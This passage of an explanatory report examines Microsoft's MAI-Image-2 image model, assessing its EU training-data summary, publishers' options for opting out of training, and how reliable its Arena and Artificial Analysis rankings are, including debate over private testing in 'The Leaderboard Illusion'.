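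The form also asks for the most relevant domain names among the crawled websites, but Microsoft gave only types of site: image hosts, blogging and social platforms, online shops and regional portals. It said that "a handful of large social platforms and hosts" supplied a disproportionate share, without naming them. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported doubts about the scope of the Commission's requirement to list the top 10 percent. But if a handful of sites dominate the crawl, Microsoft could have named them however the Commission defines that 10 percent. It cited confidentiality for not naming its private suppliers, but gave no reason for leaving out the websites.

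The omission is common across the industry. In AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (7 August 2026), the researchers wrote that no provider had identified the specific websites it crawled. They also criticised Microsoft for writing that it "may" use certain measures against illegal content, because readers can't tell whether it did. That wording doesn't appear in the summary for MAI-Image-2, so the criticism presumably concerns another Microsoft model. But the MAI-Image-2 summary is hardly more informative, since its entire answer on illegal content is that Microsoft "follows applicable laws and best practices". Microsoft also refers readers to this answer for an explanation of how it filtered the images from large platforms.

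Microsoft's answer on copyright is also incomplete. The company confirmed that the data included protected material, but for details it referred only to the section on private deals. Copyright generally covers a photograph from the moment someone takes it, including one posted on a blog or social network, so the crawled images must also have included many protected works.

The lab's scores are a reasonable guide to how well Microsoft completed the form, but the form limits how much readers can learn from even a high-scoring answer. For private data, Microsoft received 89.12% for transparency and 100% for usefulness without naming a single supplier. Developers are asked to list private datasets from third parties only if their use is publicly known, so they can answer correctly and still tell readers very little. The summary also received full marks for consistency, although it contains at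 least one small contradiction. Microsoft ticked only "Image" as the type of data it obtained from these third parties, then described that data as including text captions.

The quality of disclosure varies widely among image generators. By late 2026, the AI Accountability Lab had found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*. OpenAI's GPT Images 2.0 received the same grades as MAI-Image-2, while Midjourney did worse, with a D for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Adobe's Firefly matched MAI-Image-2's C+ for transparency but received a B+ for usefulness. Bria AI's FIBO received a B+ for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, which shows that a developer of a commercial image model can disclose much more than Microsoft did. The lab found no summary for several other image generators that it believed needed one, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash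 Image.

### Can a website refuse training and stay in Bing?

EU copyright law allows companies to copy publicly accessible works for automated analysis unless the rights holder has reserved that right. The legality of copying the crawled images therefore depends partly on whether website owners had a workable way to refuse.

The best-known way to opt out is robots.txt, a file that lists which pages of a site crawlers may visit. Microsoft says that Bingbot follows these files and that it checked the crawled data against them again when it used the data for training. A site that blocks Bingbot should therefore keep its images out of later models. But Microsoft says Bingbot's purpose is to "index web content for both search and model training", and it names no separate crawler for training. If a site blocks Bingbot completely, Bing can't read its pages for search either, which could seriously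 hurt a shop or newspaper that depends on visitors from search engines.

A site would need an instruction in its pages to forbid training while still allowing indexing. Microsoft says it excludes sources "that have opted out of training using web controls that we published". In the data summary, it says its crawlers respect several such tags, and it links to a September 2023 Bing announcement about controlling the use of content in Bing Chat, the forerunner of Copilot. It doesn't list the tags in the summary or confirm that it applied them to MAI-Image-2's images. The only control it names when describing how it filtered that data is robots.txt.

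Bing's newer documentation deals mainly with search results and AI answers:

- The data-nosnippet attribute keeps a marked section of a page out of search previews and AI answers. Bing still indexes the section and can use it to rank the page.
- The NOARCHIVE tag keeps a page's content out of Copilot's answers, according to Search Engine Journal, a trade publication.
- The NOCACHE tag limits Copilot to the page's address, title and snippet.
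- The noindex tag removes the page from Bing's index altogether.

Copilot can look up a page to answer a question even if no model was trained on it, and an image model may have learned from a photograph that Copilot never displays. A rule about Copilot's answers therefore doesn't establish how Microsoft selected training images. NOARCHIVE is still the most likely way to keep a page out of training but in search, because it is the strictest of these tags that doesn't remove a page from the index.

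Website owners can therefore probably refuse training without leaving Bing, but the only method Microsoft confirms for this model can also remove their sites from search results. Microsoft describes controls for web publishers as "helpful but not the complete solution" and says it is working with publishers and standards bodies on a common approach.

Even a clear tag would not help everyone whose pictures Microsoft used. A website's owner controls its robots.txt file and the tags in its pages, so an illustrator who posts drawings on a social network usually depends on the network to refuse on her behalf. This matters especially for MAI-Image-2 because so many of its images came from a few large platforms. A site that blocked Bingbot after January 2026 was also too late to affect MAI-Image-2, because the crawl had ended and the trained model doesn't change when a website changes its rules.

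### Did Microsoft disclose more about later models?

Microsoft's later summaries, *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2.5* (2026) and *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2.6 / 2.6-Flash* (2026), repeat the original almost word for word, apart from names and dates.

| | MAI-Image-2 | MAI-Image-2.5 | MAI-Image-2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last update of summary | 19 March 2026 | 31 May 2026 | 4 September 2026 |
| End of web crawl | January 2026 | May 2026 | May 2026 |
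| Data first used for training | January 2026 | April 2026 | April 2026 |
| Date on EU market | "Coming soon" | "Coming soon" | 4 September 2026 |
| Public datasets named | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia |
| Images captioned by GPT-4o | About 1,000 | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Lab's grade for transparency | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Lab's grade for usefulness | D+ | D+ | C |

Microsoft seems to have hastily adapted the summary for version 2.5 from the older model's. Its version date is still 19 March, although Microsoft didn't begin training on the data until April, and it gives the older model's number in one place. More seriously, the summary doesn't mention any examples of image edits. Microsoft described version 2.5 as rebuilt for editing images, and models usually learn to edit from pictures before and after a change, together with an instruction. Either Microsoft taught the model to edit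 in some other way, or it left an important part of the training data out of the summary.

Fuller disclosure does not easily explain the better usefulness grade for version 2.6. Microsoft corrected the model number and supplied a date for the EU market, but it added nothing about where the images came from. The lab may have credited these changes or applied its criteria differently. Microsoft repeated its promise to name private suppliers if they agreed, but as of September 2026 it had not named any.

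## Was Microsoft really among the top three?

Microsoft was third among developers on Arena when it released MAI-Image-2, as it said, but the model itself was fifth. The developer ranking counts each company once, by its best model, and Google and OpenAI had made all four models ahead of MAI-Image-2. The gaps between scores are more informative than either rank. Microsoft scored far below the second-place developer and only just above the fourth.

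### How votes become scores

Each vote on Arena compares two models' images for the same prompt. Simply counting wins would favour a model that happened to meet weak opponents. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from the results of pairwise contests, avoids this problem. It gives each model a score S, and the chance that a voter prefers an image from model A to one from model B is

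P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400))

If the scores are equal, each model has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 100 points raises the higher-scoring model's chance to 64%, 200 points to 76%, and 400 points to 91%.

A program finds the scores that make the actual votes as probable as possible. It does this by maximizing the sum, over all votes, of the logarithm of P(winner beats loser). Suppose there are only two models, and A wins 64 of 100 votes against B. The odds are 64 to 36, so A's score is 400 × log10(64/36), or about 100 points, above B's. If B also wins 64 of 100 votes against C, A's score is about 200 points above C's, and A would be expected to win 76% of their contests, even if no voter ever compared the two. Arena can therefore rank dozens of models without showing every pair equally often.

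CodeSOTA's *AI Image Generation Arena*, which reproduces Arena's ranking, describes the scores as Elo ratings that change after each vote, as in chess. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) instead mentions a "Bradley-Terry fit" for several of its leaderboards. Both methods use the same formula for the chance of winning, but Elo ratings depend on the order of the games. That makes sense for chess players, whose skill changes over time. A finished image model normally stays the same, so a Bradley–Terry fit can treat all its votes alike.

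The predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 500 points to every model's score would not change them. Arena therefore has to choose a reference point for the scale. It seems to use OpenAI's GPT Image 1, which scored exactly 1115 in the overall rankings of February, March and June 2026 and in three category rankings from April. If so, MAI-Image-2's scores from different months are comparable, because they are all relative to the same older model.

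Each score also has a margin of error. MAI-Image-2's was 8 points at launch, when it had about 6,000 votes, while a Google model with 696,000 votes had a margin of 3. According to CodeSOTA, these are 95% confidence intervals from a bootstrap, in which a program repeatedly draws random samples from the votes, recalculates the scores each time and measures how much they vary. The margins account only for chance in the voting, not for how well voters judge images.

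Arena uses the margins to give each model a rank spread, the best and worst rank it could plausibly have. LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025) lists this spread in a separate column, and the published figures fit a simple rule. A model's best rank is just below all the models whose entire intervals are above its own, and its worst rank is just above all those whose entire intervals are below. In an April text-rendering ranking, for example, MAI-Image-2 was eighth with a score of 1180 ± 9, an interval from 1171 to 1189. Five models had intervals entirely above that range, while two higher-ranked models and two lower-ranked ones overlapped with it, so its rank spread was 6 to 10.

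### Third place at launch

The scores in CodeSOTA's copy of the ranking date from the week of MAI-Image-2's launch, although the copy is labelled "Updated 2025". It includes MAI-Image-2, which Arena added on 19 March 2026, and lists 51 models. Arena didn't add a 52nd until 26 March. The last column below applies the formula to these scores.

| Model rank | Model | Developer | Lab rank | Score | Expected wins for MAI-Image-2 |
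|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | Google | 1 | 1266 ± 7 | 39% |
| 2 | GPT Image 1.5 (high fidelity) | OpenAI | 2 | 1244 ± 4 | 42% |
| 3 | Gemini 3 Pro Image (2K) | Google | | 1235 ± 5 | 43% |
| 4 | Gemini 3 Pro Image | Google | | 1232 ± 5 | 44% |
| 5 | MAI-Image-2 | Microsoft AI | 3 | 1189 ± 8 | |
| 6 | Reve 1.5 | Reve | 4 | 1177 ± 6 | 52% |
| 7 | Grok Imagine | xAI | 5 | 1173 ± 4 | 52% |
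| 8 | FLUX.2 Max | Black Forest Labs | 6 | 1167 ± 4 | 53% |

Arena's *March 2026* (2026), a monthly roundup, also says that MAI-Image-2 "debuted at #5 in Image Arena". Arena ranks labs as well as models, so Microsoft did not invent the lab rank. The same roundup calls the Chinese company Xiaomi a "top 6 lab" for code and xAI a top-five lab for understanding images.

Microsoft AI's other phrase, "the #3 model family", is less exact. It is correct if all of Google's Gemini image models belong to one family. If Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and Gemini 3 Pro Image are separate families, Microsoft's was fourth.

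The press reports that ranked the model itself third were in effect giving Microsoft's rank among labs. Neowin and The Next Web placed it behind only Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and GPT Image 1.5, the best models from Google and OpenAI, and left out the two Gemini 3 Pro entries. Microsoft later made the same mistake on a page promoting the model to developers, where it says the model "debuted at #3 on the Arena.ai community leaderboard" without mentioning labs or families.

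Microsoft was third, well behind Google and OpenAI. Google led it by 77 points and OpenAI by 55, so voters would be expected to prefer Google's image to Microsoft's in 61% of comparisons and OpenAI's in 58%. A user who tried only a few prompts could still easily see MAI-Image-2 win most of them. Scores were much closer together below Microsoft. Reve, a smaller company that makes image models, was fourth, 12 points behind. Alibaba, whose best model scored 1136, was ninth among developers and 53 points behind Microsoft, slightly less than the gap between Microsoft and OpenAI.

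MAI-Image-2 led Reve 1.5 by 12 points, a gap small enough that chance could matter. Their intervals, 1181 to 1197 and 1171 to 1183, overlapped slightly, so by the rule above MAI-Image-2 had a rank spread of 5 to 6 among models, which corresponds to third or fourth among labs. But requiring that intervals not overlap is a strict test, because both scores would have to be wrong in opposite directions for the order to change. If the two errors are independent, the margin on the difference is the square root of 8² + 6², or 10 points, so the lead of 12 ± 10 points was probably real.

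Microsoft also benefited from a gap between the top two developers and the rest, which meant a good model could debut in third place while still well short of the leaders. In December 2025, the third-ranked developer on LMArena was Black Forest Labs, a German company, with a score of 1168, while OpenAI and Google had models at 1235 or above. By the time MAI-Image-2 arrived, the score needed for third place had risen by only 9 points, to Reve's 1177.

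MAI-Image-2 was a much bigger step for Microsoft than a comparison with MAI-Image-1's debut suggests. OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026), which copied Arena's rankings, shows that by February the older model had fallen from ninth place to 23rd out of 46, with a score of 1094. When MAI-Image-2 launched, the older model was 28th with 1093. Its score had hardly changed, but newer models had overtaken it. Without MAI-Image-2, Microsoft would have been tenth among developers that week instead of third.

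### Are the model card's scores Arena's own?

Microsoft AI's model card attributes its overall and category scores to "human raters" and doesn't mention Arena. The scores are additional evidence of the model's quality only if those raters took part in a separate study rather than voting on Arena.

The card's category names suggest that its scores come from Arena. On 9 February 2026, Arena began publishing separate rankings for seven types of prompt, and the card uses the same names, such as "Photorealistic & Cinematic Imagery" and "3D Imaging & Modeling". The card's scores are also close to Arena's. The table compares them with Arena's overall scores from launch week and its category scores from 9 April.

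| Ranking | MAI-Image-1, card | MAI-Image-1, Arena | MAI-Image-2, card | MAI-Image-2, Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 1093 ± 4 | 1093 ± 4 | 1190 ± 8 | 1189 ± 8 |
| Text rendering | 1069 ± 5 | 1070 ± 5 | 1186 ± 12 | 1180 ± 9 |
| Photorealistic and cinematic | 1104 ± 5 | 1102 ± 5 | 1201 ± 12 | 1211 ± 8 |
| Portraits | 1095 ± 6 | 1094 ± 6 | 1201 ± 17 | 1216 ± 11 |

MAI-Image-1's scores differ by no more than 2 points. A separate study could have found a similar gap between the two Microsoft models, but would have had no reason to put them at the same points on the scale, because the scale's starting point is arbitrary. The margins of error also fit, since they are narrow for MAI-Image-1, which had collected about 94,000 votes on Arena, and wide for the newer MAI-Image-2. By April, MAI-Image-2 had more votes and its margins had shrunk, while its scores had moved by amounts that chance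 could explain. Arena also reported that MAI-Image-2 gained 115 points over MAI-Image-1 in text rendering, compared with 117 in the card.

The card's two criteria, intent and attractiveness, match Arena less well, because Arena's voters simply choose the image they prefer. Microsoft AI may have been describing what it thought voters considered. The numbers are much stronger evidence than this wording, and they almost certainly come from Arena, probably from a day or two before the launch.

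MAI-Image-2 scored 97 points higher than MAI-Image-1 on Arena, so it would be expected to win 64% of comparisons between the two, or 62% to 65% given the margins of error. By category, the expected share ranges from 62% for cartoons, anime and fantasy to 66% for text rendering. Because this gain was also measured on Arena, it can't independently confirm the model's ranking there.

The card's claim that MAI-Image-2 generally matched or beat "comparable models" is also hard to defend given Arena's ranking. Four models from Google and OpenAI scored at least 43 points higher, so the claim is true only if Microsoft AI didn't consider them comparable.

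The card is dated 18 March, a day before Arena listed the model. If the scores are Arena's, thousands of people must have voted on MAI-Image-2 while it was still anonymous, and the top-three claim at launch rested largely on votes cast before the public knew the model existed. Arena allows anonymous testing, and since September 2025 it has marked the scores of models tested this way as "preliminary" until they collect enough votes after release.

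### Stronger in photographs than in lettering

The overall score hides large differences between categories. Arena (2026) gives developers' names but not model names in its April rankings. Microsoft had only two models on the list at the time, and the lower-scoring one matches MAI-Image-1 in every category, so the higher-scoring one must be MAI-Image-2.

MAI-Image-2 ranked eighth of 54 models for text rendering on 9 April. Its score of 1180 put Microsoft fifth among developers, behind Google (1292), OpenAI (1256), Reve (1215) and xAI (1189). Voters would be expected to prefer Google's best model to MAI-Image-2 in 66% of comparisons. MAI-Image-2 gained more than 100 points over MAI-Image-1, but the earlier model had been so weak at text rendering that Microsoft remained outside the top three.

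By contrast, Arena ranked MAI-Image-2 fifth for photorealistic and cinematic images, with a score of 1211, again behind only Google and OpenAI models. It was 29 points ahead of xAI, the next developer, and no other model's interval overlapped with its. It also ranked fifth for portraits, 25 points ahead of xAI. Voters would be expected to choose MAI-Image-2 over the leading model more often in these categories, in 42% of comparisons for photorealistic images and 43% for portraits, compared with 34% for text.

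This helped Microsoft's overall rank because photorealistic prompts were the most common. Arena found that they made up about 43% of all prompts, while 3D images accounted for about 10%. A prompt can belong to several categories, so the shares add up to more than 100%. If posters and infographics had made up a larger share of the prompts, Microsoft might well have finished behind Reve.

### From fifth to eleventh by June

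Newer models soon pushed MAI-Image-2 down the list, although its score barely changed.

| Date in 2026 | Ranking | MAI-Image-2's rank | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19–26 March | Overall | 5th of 51 | 1189 ± 8 |
| 9 April | Photorealistic and cinematic | 5th of 54 | 1211 ± 8 |
| 9 April | Portraits | 5th of 54 | 1216 ± 11 |
| 9 April | Text rendering | 8th of 54 | 1180 ± 9 |
| 5 June | Overall | 11th of 70 | 1183 ± 5 |
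| 21 November | Product and commercial design | 29th of 87 | Not shown |
| 29 November | Art | 31st of 88 | Not shown |

The June ranking also omits model names, and by then it had three Microsoft entries, with scores of 1253, 1183 and 1093. The last matches MAI-Image-1 in score and number of votes. In late May, Arena announced that a preview of MAI-Image-2.5 had entered with a score of 1254, 72 points above MAI-Image-2, according to a copy of the post on TraeAI. That puts MAI-Image-2 at 1182, so it must be the entry with 1183.

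On 21 April, about a month after MAI-Image-2 launched, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 pushed it out of the top five. Duke University's *A New Top Banana* (2026) reported at the end of April that GPT Image 2 led the ranking by more than 240 points, and said this was because it plans the layout and checks the spelling before it draws. Arena revised the score on 5 May to reflect votes from all its users, and a month later GPT Image 2's lead over the next model was down to 112 points. It was 202 points ahead of MAI-Image-2, which would be expected to win 24% of comparisons between them. At launch, MAI-Image-2 would have been expected to win 39% against the strongest model.

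GPT Image 2 did not affect Microsoft's rank among labs, because OpenAI was already ahead. The first clear threat to third place came on 6 May, when Arena added a new version of xAI's Grok Imagine, which had a score of 1234 by June. Judging by the June scores, MAI-Image-2 kept Microsoft in third place for about seven weeks. After that, the company needed a newer model to stay near the top.

The six models that moved ahead of MAI-Image-2 between March and June were all new to the list: GPT Image 2, Reve 2.0, MAI-Image-2.5, the new Grok Imagine, Ideogram 4.0 and one from Luma AI. By June, MAI-Image-2 had eight times as many votes as at launch, so the later ranking is a useful check on Microsoft's original claim. Reve 1.5, the closest rival in March, had fallen from 1177 to 1153, and MAI-Image-2's lead over it had grown from 12 points to 30. The closest older rival was now xAI's original Grok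 Imagine, at 1174 ± 3. The top of its interval, 1177, was just below the bottom of MAI-Image-2's, 1178. Microsoft's third place among the developers listed in March 2026 therefore looks more secure now than it did when Microsoft announced it.

Arena had almost stopped collecting votes on MAI-Image-2 by then. The model's total rose by 74, from 48,721 in Arena's 3 June ranking to 48,795 in its 5 June ranking, while MAI-Image-2.5 gained nearly 2,000 votes. With so few new votes, MAI-Image-2's score could hardly change, and any further change in its rank depended almost entirely on other models joining the list.

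Many models later overtook MAI-Image-2. Arena ranked it 29th for product and commercial design on 21 November and 31st for art eight days later. Three of the models ahead of it in each category were Microsoft's own successors to it. These category ranks aren't directly comparable with its eleventh place overall in June, but they show how far the competition had moved. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst led the art ranking with a score of 1422. If MAI-Image-2 still had roughly the 1191 that its model card gave for art, voters would prefer its picture to the leader's about one time in five.

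## How well does Arena measure image quality?

Arena measures which images its visitors prefer, and it does that well once enough people have voted. It doesn't check whether a picture is correct, and a score published on launch day can be far off. MAI-Image-2's score held up over the following months, but Artificial Analysis, a company that runs a similar public vote, ranks the model lower. On its figures, Microsoft was about seventh among the developers of models released by March 2026, rather than third as on Arena.

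### What a vote records

A vote on Arena records one person's preference between two images made from the same prompt by unnamed models. The voter usually wrote the prompt, although Arena also used ready-made ones and ranked models separately on them until February 2026. Someone who asks for a birthday card for a grandmother who keeps bees knows what they had in mind, so they can judge whether each image fits the request and whether they would want to send it.

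Image quality is difficult to measure automatically. *WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes several generations of automatic tests. Early methods compared the statistics of generated images with those of real ones and ignored the prompt, so a model could score well with attractive pictures of the wrong thing. Later methods measured how well an image matched its prompt, but they were poor at checking positions and which property belonged to which object, as in "a red cup on a blue plate". Developers now also use vision language models as judges, but these sometimes miss mistakes in lettering. People can object to a waxy face or a cluttered layout without needing a rule for it.

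An Arena vote records which image the voter preferred, but not why. Suppose two models draw a café poster, and one produces more appetising oranges while the other gets every price right. A vote from someone who liked the oranges counts as much as one from someone who checked every price. A slight preference also counts as much as a strong one, so a model that is slightly better on most prompts can outscore one that is far better on a few.

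Arena's scores also leave out things that matter to people who use these models for work, including speed, cost and how often a model refuses a prompt. Arena now shows a median cost per image beside many of its scores, but it lacks enough data to do so for MAI-Image-2. An attractive diagram of the heart with two labels swapped can win if the voter doesn't know anatomy. Arena (2026) introduced a ranking in July that takes factual accuracy into account, but only for text and search models. Each vote compares one image from each model, so a designer who needs ten matching illustrations can't tell from the score how many attempts they will take.

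### Which votes Arena counts

Arena changed its vote counting twice in the ten weeks before MAI-Image-2's launch. On 13 January 2026, it began removing duplicate votes from the text-to-image ranking. Scores are calculated as if every vote were separate evidence, so duplicates make a score look more certain than it is. Arena also applied its existing filters more consistently, including one that detects when a model's identity has leaked to the voter. According to Arena, the changes barely affected the rankings, though models with few votes could move more.

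The second change, on 9 February, removed far more. Arena had analysed over 4 million prompts and found that many were not usable requests for a picture. One was a request for a one-page résumé in plain text, another described camera movements for a video, and another read "Random sfw". Others were requests to edit an image that the user had not uploaded. Arena now uses a language model to screen prompts, and this filter removed about 15% of them.

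If neither image can satisfy a prompt, the vote is close to a coin toss. Coin tosses push models' scores together. Suppose voters prefer model A to model B in 64% of comparisons on sensible prompts, which corresponds to a gap of 100 points. If 15% of all votes are coin tosses, A's share falls to

0.85 × 64% + 0.15 × 50% = 61.9%

and the gap shrinks to 84 points. Arena observed the reverse when it removed the bad prompts: strong models gained points and weak ones lost them. MAI-Image-2 joined the ranking after this change, so its score is less affected by such noise than an equally large sample of votes would have been a few months earlier.

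Filtering can't remove every voter bias. In May 2026, Arena reported that people in one type of comparison favoured the model on the left, and it began correcting for this in its text, vision, search and document rankings. It didn't list text-to-image. If Arena places models on the left and right at random, a preference for one side, like random votes, makes the differences between models look smaller but doesn't favour any developer.

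On the same day as the filter, Arena introduced its seven prompt categories because a single ranking hid large differences between models. In its data from 28 January, one of Alibaba's Qwen models was 13th overall but sixth for portraits. FLUX.2-dev, from Black Forest Labs, did well in art, product design and text rendering but poorly in portraits. A company that makes packaging would learn more from a model's rank for text rendering than from its overall rank.

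The categories overlap, though. Daily News' *Arena Analyzes 3M+ Votes on Image Generation Evaluation Categories* summarised Arena's analysis of more than 3 million votes, which found an overlap of 64% between photorealistic images and portraits, 36% between commercial design and text rendering, and less than 1% between photorealistic images and art. MAI-Image-2's fifth places for photorealism and portraits in April must therefore rest partly on the same votes, which makes them weaker evidence than fifth places in two unrelated categories would be. Its result in art adds more information because it comes from almost entirely different prompts.

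### How far an early score can move

Launch-day scores can be unreliable. On 21 April, Arena (2026) announced that OpenAI's GPT Image 2 had scored 1512 and led Google's best model by 242 points, the largest lead Arena had ever seen. By 5 June, its score had fallen to 1385.

| | 21 April 2026 | 5 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 1512 | 1385 |
| Google's best model | 1270 | 1269 |
| Gap | 242 | 116 |
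| Expected wins for GPT Image 2 | 80% | 66% |

Google's score hardly changed, so nearly all of the difference came from GPT Image 2. Chance can't explain the 127-point fall in its score. Its margin of error in June was 6 points, and MAI-Image-2's at launch was only 8.

Arena revised the score in May to reflect its "full user base", which implies that the first score came from a narrower group of users, but Arena did not describe that group. Those users may have written different kinds of prompts, or cared more about GPT Image 2's strengths, such as lettering. The margin of error only estimates how much the score would vary if Arena collected more votes from the same kind of people on the same kind of prompts, so a score from an unrepresentative group can have a small margin of error and still be wrong.

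GPT Image 2 kept first place because its lead was so large. Most models have much smaller leads. When MAI-Image-2 launched, it was 12 points ahead of Reve 1.5, less than a tenth of GPT Image 2's later drop in score. A launch-day rank that depends on such a small lead is provisional, even if the published margins of error are narrow. Nobody could have known in March that MAI-Image-2's score would fall by only 6 points by June.

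Arena's rules allow for some of this uncertainty. Arena (2026) marks scores from anonymous testing as preliminary, which is a useful warning, though a company can leave the label out of a press release. Arena also requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model, and usually collects more. The margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes, so MAI-Image-2 would have had a margin of about 20 points with only 1,000 votes.

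### Private testing and "The Leaderboard Illusion"

Developers can also affect their scores by choosing which version of a model to release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* explains that Arena sends the results of an anonymous test privately to the developer. A developer may test several versions this way, and the public sees a version's score only if the developer releases it.

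Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argue that this inflates scores. Suppose a developer tests N versions that are all equally good. Their scores S_1, S_2, …, S_N will still differ by chance, and the highest is likely to be one that was lucky. On average, the best score is higher than that of a version picked at random:

E[max(S_1, …, S_N)] > E[S_k]

Picking the highest-scoring of several versions inflates the score more when scores are noisier. MAI-Image-2's score at launch had a margin of error of 8 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4. With that much noise, the best of ten equally good versions would score about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 8 points too high.

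Singh and colleagues collected comparisons from Arena between January and March 2025 to find out how common private testing was. They identified 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Meta's total rose to 43 when they included Arena's separate ranking for models that interpret images. They found no private versions from academic laboratories.

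They also tried the strategy themselves. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. A simulation of the same strategy is less useful because the paper reports it inconsistently. A summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20.

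Arena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the simulated gain depended on the researchers' arbitrary assumption about how much the versions would vary. In Arena's own analysis, testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes raised the best score by about 11 points, close to the 13 points the calculation above would give for 50 equally good versions. Arena also said that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024.

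Arena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference between their scores was due to chance. That is correct but doesn't answer the objection, because a developer can benefit from chance by discarding the copy that scored 1052 and publishing the one that scored 1069. Arena's better argument is that the advantage disappears as new people vote, because the developer can't select votes cast after the release. Private testing therefore distorts a score most on launch day, when companies publicise their ranks.

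Singh and colleagues also worried that developers would adapt their models to Arena's voters without making them better in general. When they raised the share of Arena data in a language model's training examples from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so it doesn't show what human voters would have preferred.

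The clearest known case of such adaptation also involves a text model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. In April 2025, Arena said Meta should have made clear that the version it submitted was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the publicly available version to its ranking separately and tightened its rules.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* discloses that several of the researchers who wrote it work for Cohere, an AI company that competes on Arena. Its evidence concerns chatbots and models that answer questions about images. Choosing the best of several scores inflates the results of image generators in the same way, but the paper's figures for how often companies do this may not apply to them.

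More direct evidence that image models can be adapted to Arena's voters came in October 2026, when Arena reported that it had further trained FLUX.2-dev using 5 million of its own votes and explicit criteria for good images. The new version rose to second place in the live text-to-image ranking. The training may have improved the images for everyone, or tailored them to the particular tastes of Arena's visitors. The ranking can't show which, because it is based on those visitors' votes.

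Microsoft has not disclosed how many anonymous versions of MAI-Image-2 it submitted before the launch, or whether it used Arena votes in training. If it had picked the best of ten equally good versions, the model's 12-point lead over Reve 1.5 at launch would have been overstated by about 6 points, unless Reve had done the same.

This criticism applies much less to the June ranking. Votes from before the launch made up at most an eighth of MAI-Image-2's total by then, so a lucky start would have added less than a point to its score. Private testing may have helped Microsoft choose a version that Arena's voters liked, but luck alone can't have produced the model's 30-point lead over Reve 1.5 in June.

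### A lower place on Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis also asks people to choose between two anonymous images. When its ranking began, the company supplied the prompts and asked which image reflected the prompt better, according to *Image Generators in the Arena*. Arena's visitors mostly write their own prompts and choose the image they prefer. A beautiful image that ignores part of the prompt should therefore do better on Arena than on Artificial Analysis.

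In the autumn of 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* ranked MAI-Image-2 38th of 165 models, with a plausible range of 32nd to 41st. Most of the models ahead of it were newer. Among models released by the end of March 2026, it ranked 13th, and Microsoft ranked seventh among developers, behind Google, OpenAI, ByteDance, Black Forest Labs, Alibaba and xAI. The gap between Microsoft and xAI was small enough to be chance, so Microsoft could have been sixth.

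The next table compares how far other models were ahead of MAI-Image-2 on each site. A negative number means the other model was behind.

| Model | Lead on Arena, March 2026 | Lead on Artificial Analysis, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | 77 | 115 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 55 | 96 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 43 | 91 |
| FLUX.2 Max | −22 | 12 |
| GPT Image 1 | −74 | 1 |

MAI-Image-2 did worse against all five models on Artificial Analysis than on Arena. The largest difference is for GPT Image 1, which MAI-Image-2 beat comfortably on Arena but only matched on Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis tested GPT Image 1 at its high quality setting. Arena may have used a different setting, which could explain part of the change but is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Alibaba's best model also did better against MAI-Image-2, going from 53 points behind on Arena to 17 points ahead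 on Artificial Analysis.

The type of prompt is a more likely explanation. Arena's visitors often ask for photorealistic images, which are MAI-Image-2's strength, and a site that chooses its own prompts may ask for fewer of these. The wording of the question voters answer could also matter if MAI-Image-2's images are more attractive than they are faithful to the prompt. MAI-Image-2 had only 2,553 votes on Artificial Analysis, but its 9-point margin of error was too small to explain differences this large.

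On both Arena and Artificial Analysis, MAI-Image-2 scored well below the best models from Google and OpenAI and far above MAI-Image-1, which it led by 145 points on Artificial Analysis. Its place in the crowded group below the leaders differed between the two sites, so Microsoft's third place on Arena was genuine but depended on that site's particular mix of voters and prompts.

Arena and Artificial Analysis each set their own scale, so their scores can't be compared directly. Artificial Analysis' *MAI-Image-2 Quality, Generation Time & Price Analysis* gives the model a score of about 1187, which is close to its 1189 on Arena at launch only by coincidence. On the scale Artificial Analysis used then, GPT Image 2 scored 1339, 152 points more than MAI-Image-2. In the autumn ranking, both scores were about 170 points lower, at 1171 for GPT Image 2 and 1009 for MAI-Image-2, but the gap was similar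 at 162 points.

Microsoft AI's *Pushing the quality-cost frontier with MAI Image 2.6* reports that the newer model ranked second for text-to-image on both Arena and Artificial Analysis. Similar results from two sets of voters are stronger evidence than the single ranking the company had cited for MAI-Image-2.

### Tests of spelling and prompt-following

Some benchmarks separately score the qualities that an Arena vote combines. Liang and colleagues at Tencent developed WeGenBench with two Chinese universities. It has 4,000 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese. Half of the prompts in each language test lettering, and the rest cover subjects such as portraits, food, buildings and logos.

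Each prompt has labels for the abilities it requires. Among the general English prompts, for instance, 20.3% test whether a model leaves out something the user doesn't want. The general prompts have five levels of difficulty. The easiest name one or two things without further conditions, while prompts at the fourth level name at least seven and combine several constraints.

WeGenBench produces three kinds of score:

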